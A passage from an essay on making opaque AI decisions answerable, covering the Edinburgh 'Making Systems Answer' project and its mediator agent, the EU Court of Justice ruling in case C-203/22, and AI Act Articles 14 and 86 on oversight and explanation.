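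Looking for challenges to the model's result is the most promising proposal for someone who has to work with an opaque model. A doctor who has looked for challenges and found none can tell her patient that the image was clear, that the two scans were comparable and that a second reader agreed. Unlike the program's track record, these reasons are about his own case. She can also say what would have changed her mind. The method could also help operators who would otherwise have no reasons of their own, if the tools make them look at the evidence before they accept a result.

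Designers can only build tools for the mistakes they expect, though. If nobody knows that a system confuses camera tripods with rifles, the commander will get no warning about tripods. People would learn to click past the warnings if there were too many. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman support their method with argument and worked cases. The nearest experimental evidence is the flying simulation by Skitka and her colleagues. All the students in it had other instruments to check the computer against, so it does not show how much such tools help. A proper test would give the tools to only some of the doctors, include some wrong recommendations, and then have patients question all the doctors.

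### What people want to be told

Meaningful human control and defeaters centre on the operator, while Making Systems Answer, a project at the University of Edinburgh, focused more on the people who ask for answers. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos led it, with colleagues in law, philosophy and computing.

The team began with 12 exploratory conversations and 13 interviews with people such as clinicians, data scientists and policy advisers in health, finance and government. They then planned four focus groups of eight people, one for each of these sectors and one for the general public, followed by workshops. An early summary by Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*, describes three kinds of answers that people wanted: practical answers about how a system works, reasons for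 what it did, and information about who else relies on it. The third kind mattered more in health than elsewhere. Patients wanted to know whether their clinician used the system often and whether other patients like them depended on it.

A doctor can answer that last kind of question without understanding the model, which gives some support to people who put a good track record first. But the answer may reassure a patient more than it informs him, because he learns very little about the shadow on his lung from hearing that his doctor uses the program every day.

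The researchers also found that organisations accepted the need to give answers but relied on their experience before AI to guess what people would ask. In *Regulation of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2024), Louise Hatherall, a legal researcher on the project, objects to a similar guess in many studies of trust, which assume that trust will rise whenever developers make a system more transparent. Her work compares the answers people say they need with new British and European rules. She and Nayha Sethi took up the same subject in a journal article, *Regulating for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2024).

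In their next article, *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability*, Hatherall and Sethi (2025) analysed the four focus groups. They found that answers helped in some contexts, and that people often wanted to hear about the future and about how an organisation had built its values into the system. A family at the emergency department might care less about why the program failed than about what the hospital will do before the next patient arrives. The doctor on duty can answer that only if someone with the power to change things has told her the plan.

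In the focus groups, the public and professionals also disagreed about what counts as harm. So if an organisation offers answers only to people it thinks it has harmed, some who feel entitled to ask will never get a reply. Thirty-two people are too few to show how common any of these views are, and the studies asked what people wanted to hear, which may differ from what would help them.

In 2025 the team turned its work into *Making Systems Answer: A Practitioner's Handbook for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, which gives practical recommendations to organisations that use AI to make decisions and to those who design or regulate it. The handbook is meant to make organisations better at answering for what their systems do, so it deals mainly with long chains and with workplaces where nobody asks. The team hopes it will be widely used in industry and government, but admits that ideas from the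 humanities and social sciences can be hard to apply day to day on a large scale. To find out whether the handbook works, someone would have to compare organisations that follow it with similar ones that do not.

### A program that finds the right person

The Edinburgh team also built a prototype of a dialogue tool they call a mediator agent. Organisations may be willing to explain themselves but find answering every question a burden, and it is often unclear who is qualified to answer. In *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023) proposed using the tool as an intermediary between the organisation and people harmed by automated decisions. Someone could use it to ask for clarification, find out what the organisation is doing about a complaint, and request a remedy. The team expected the tool to make answers faster and more consistent,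 and to make it easier to see where a system fails.

The tool would help most where nobody now asks for an explanation. The applicant who ranked 212th because she had looked after her father could write to it the morning she was rejected, while the recruiter still had the file. The tool could also reveal patterns to the company that no individual letter would show, such as 40 rejected applicants asking about gaps in employment.

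*Understanding user trust and expectations in answerable sociotechnical systems* reports the main test so far, in which people trusted an organisation no more and no less when it gave explanations and offered remedies through a mediator agent. This result concerns trust, so people may still have understood the decisions better. But it counts against the hope that an organisation can earn trust by automating its answers. The team's earlier interviews and discussions suggested that people accept answers from a machine only when little is at stake.

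Vallor and Vierkant, who both worked on the project, give a reason to expect this. They argue that any attempt to make AI systems answerable must first deal with the fact that a machine has nothing to lose. A mediator agent therefore seems more useful for connecting people than for speaking on an organisation's behalf. If it answers applicants so smoothly that none reaches the recruiter, they may be satisfied, but she loses her last prompt to ask whether the rule about employment gaps is fair.

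### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found the customer's finances too weak. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached this result. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authority enforcing the ruling thought the explanation was sufficient and refused to act. A Vienna court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the customer could demand under the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

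The Court ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, briefly and in language the customer can understand. A complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough. It may be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. If a company considers some of this information a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the customer can see.

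The European ruling is a direct remedy for secrecy. The judges in the Loomis case never found out how COMPAS weighed his answers, but under the ruling a court can insist on seeing such information. The ruling does less about opacity, because a credit agency can rerun even the most opaque model with a higher income and report the new score without anyone there understanding why it changed. The right also covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it would usually not cover a patient whose doctor makes the final decision. However, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

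Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its results, override or stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. *Regulating for trust* argues that measures to raise this awareness are unlikely to do much to change how people trust AI, and that rules about which tasks AI may perform are likely to do more.

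Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. April could use this right against Herbert's company, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. The patient with the flagged scan probably could not. Most diagnostic programs count as high-risk because they are medical devices, and Article 86 does not cover systems classified that way. It does cover programs that sort emergency patients.

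These rules will take time to have any effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original start date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But it depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and those were postponed too. Anyone who invokes it before December 2027 may first have to argue about whether it covers any system yet.

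### An operator who understands, or a prepared text?

A company can meet much of its duty to explain with a form letter. Its lawyers write the text once, and software fills in the applicant's score and the change that would have raised it. Such a letter is better than no explanation, and it might have been all the Austrian customer needed. But in that case the duty to explain belonged to the credit agency, so the phone company employee who had to refuse the contract would have understood the decision no better than before.

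Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, which is closer to the person who made the decision. But it does not require that person to give the explanation, or anyone to be available for a second question. The recruiter's company could ask its software supplier to write the explanation. Article 14 is meant to ensure that somebody is able to understand the system, and Article 86 that somebody explains the decision, but the Act does not require them to be the same person. Tracing requires one person who can do both, and so, within a single software project, does LLVM's rule that contributors must be able to answer reviewers' questions about their own code.

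Research on accountability also gives reason to doubt that a form letter changes how anyone decides. A recruiter who knows the legal department will handle any request does not expect to justify herself to anyone.

Penalties may not change this either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a rich company can simply pay a fine, and that critics have called the EU's data protection law toothless. Larger fines might lead companies to write their letters more carefully, since the letter is what they would have to defend.

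There is not yet enough experience with the AI Act to say which result is more common, but a regulator could find out with a simple check. It could pick a few rejected applications, visit the recruiter without warning and ask her a question the letters don't answer, such as whether she would have interviewed the woman who looked after her father if the software had ignored the gap. If she has to call the supplier to find out, the company has sent an explanation of its decision even though none of its employees can explain it.
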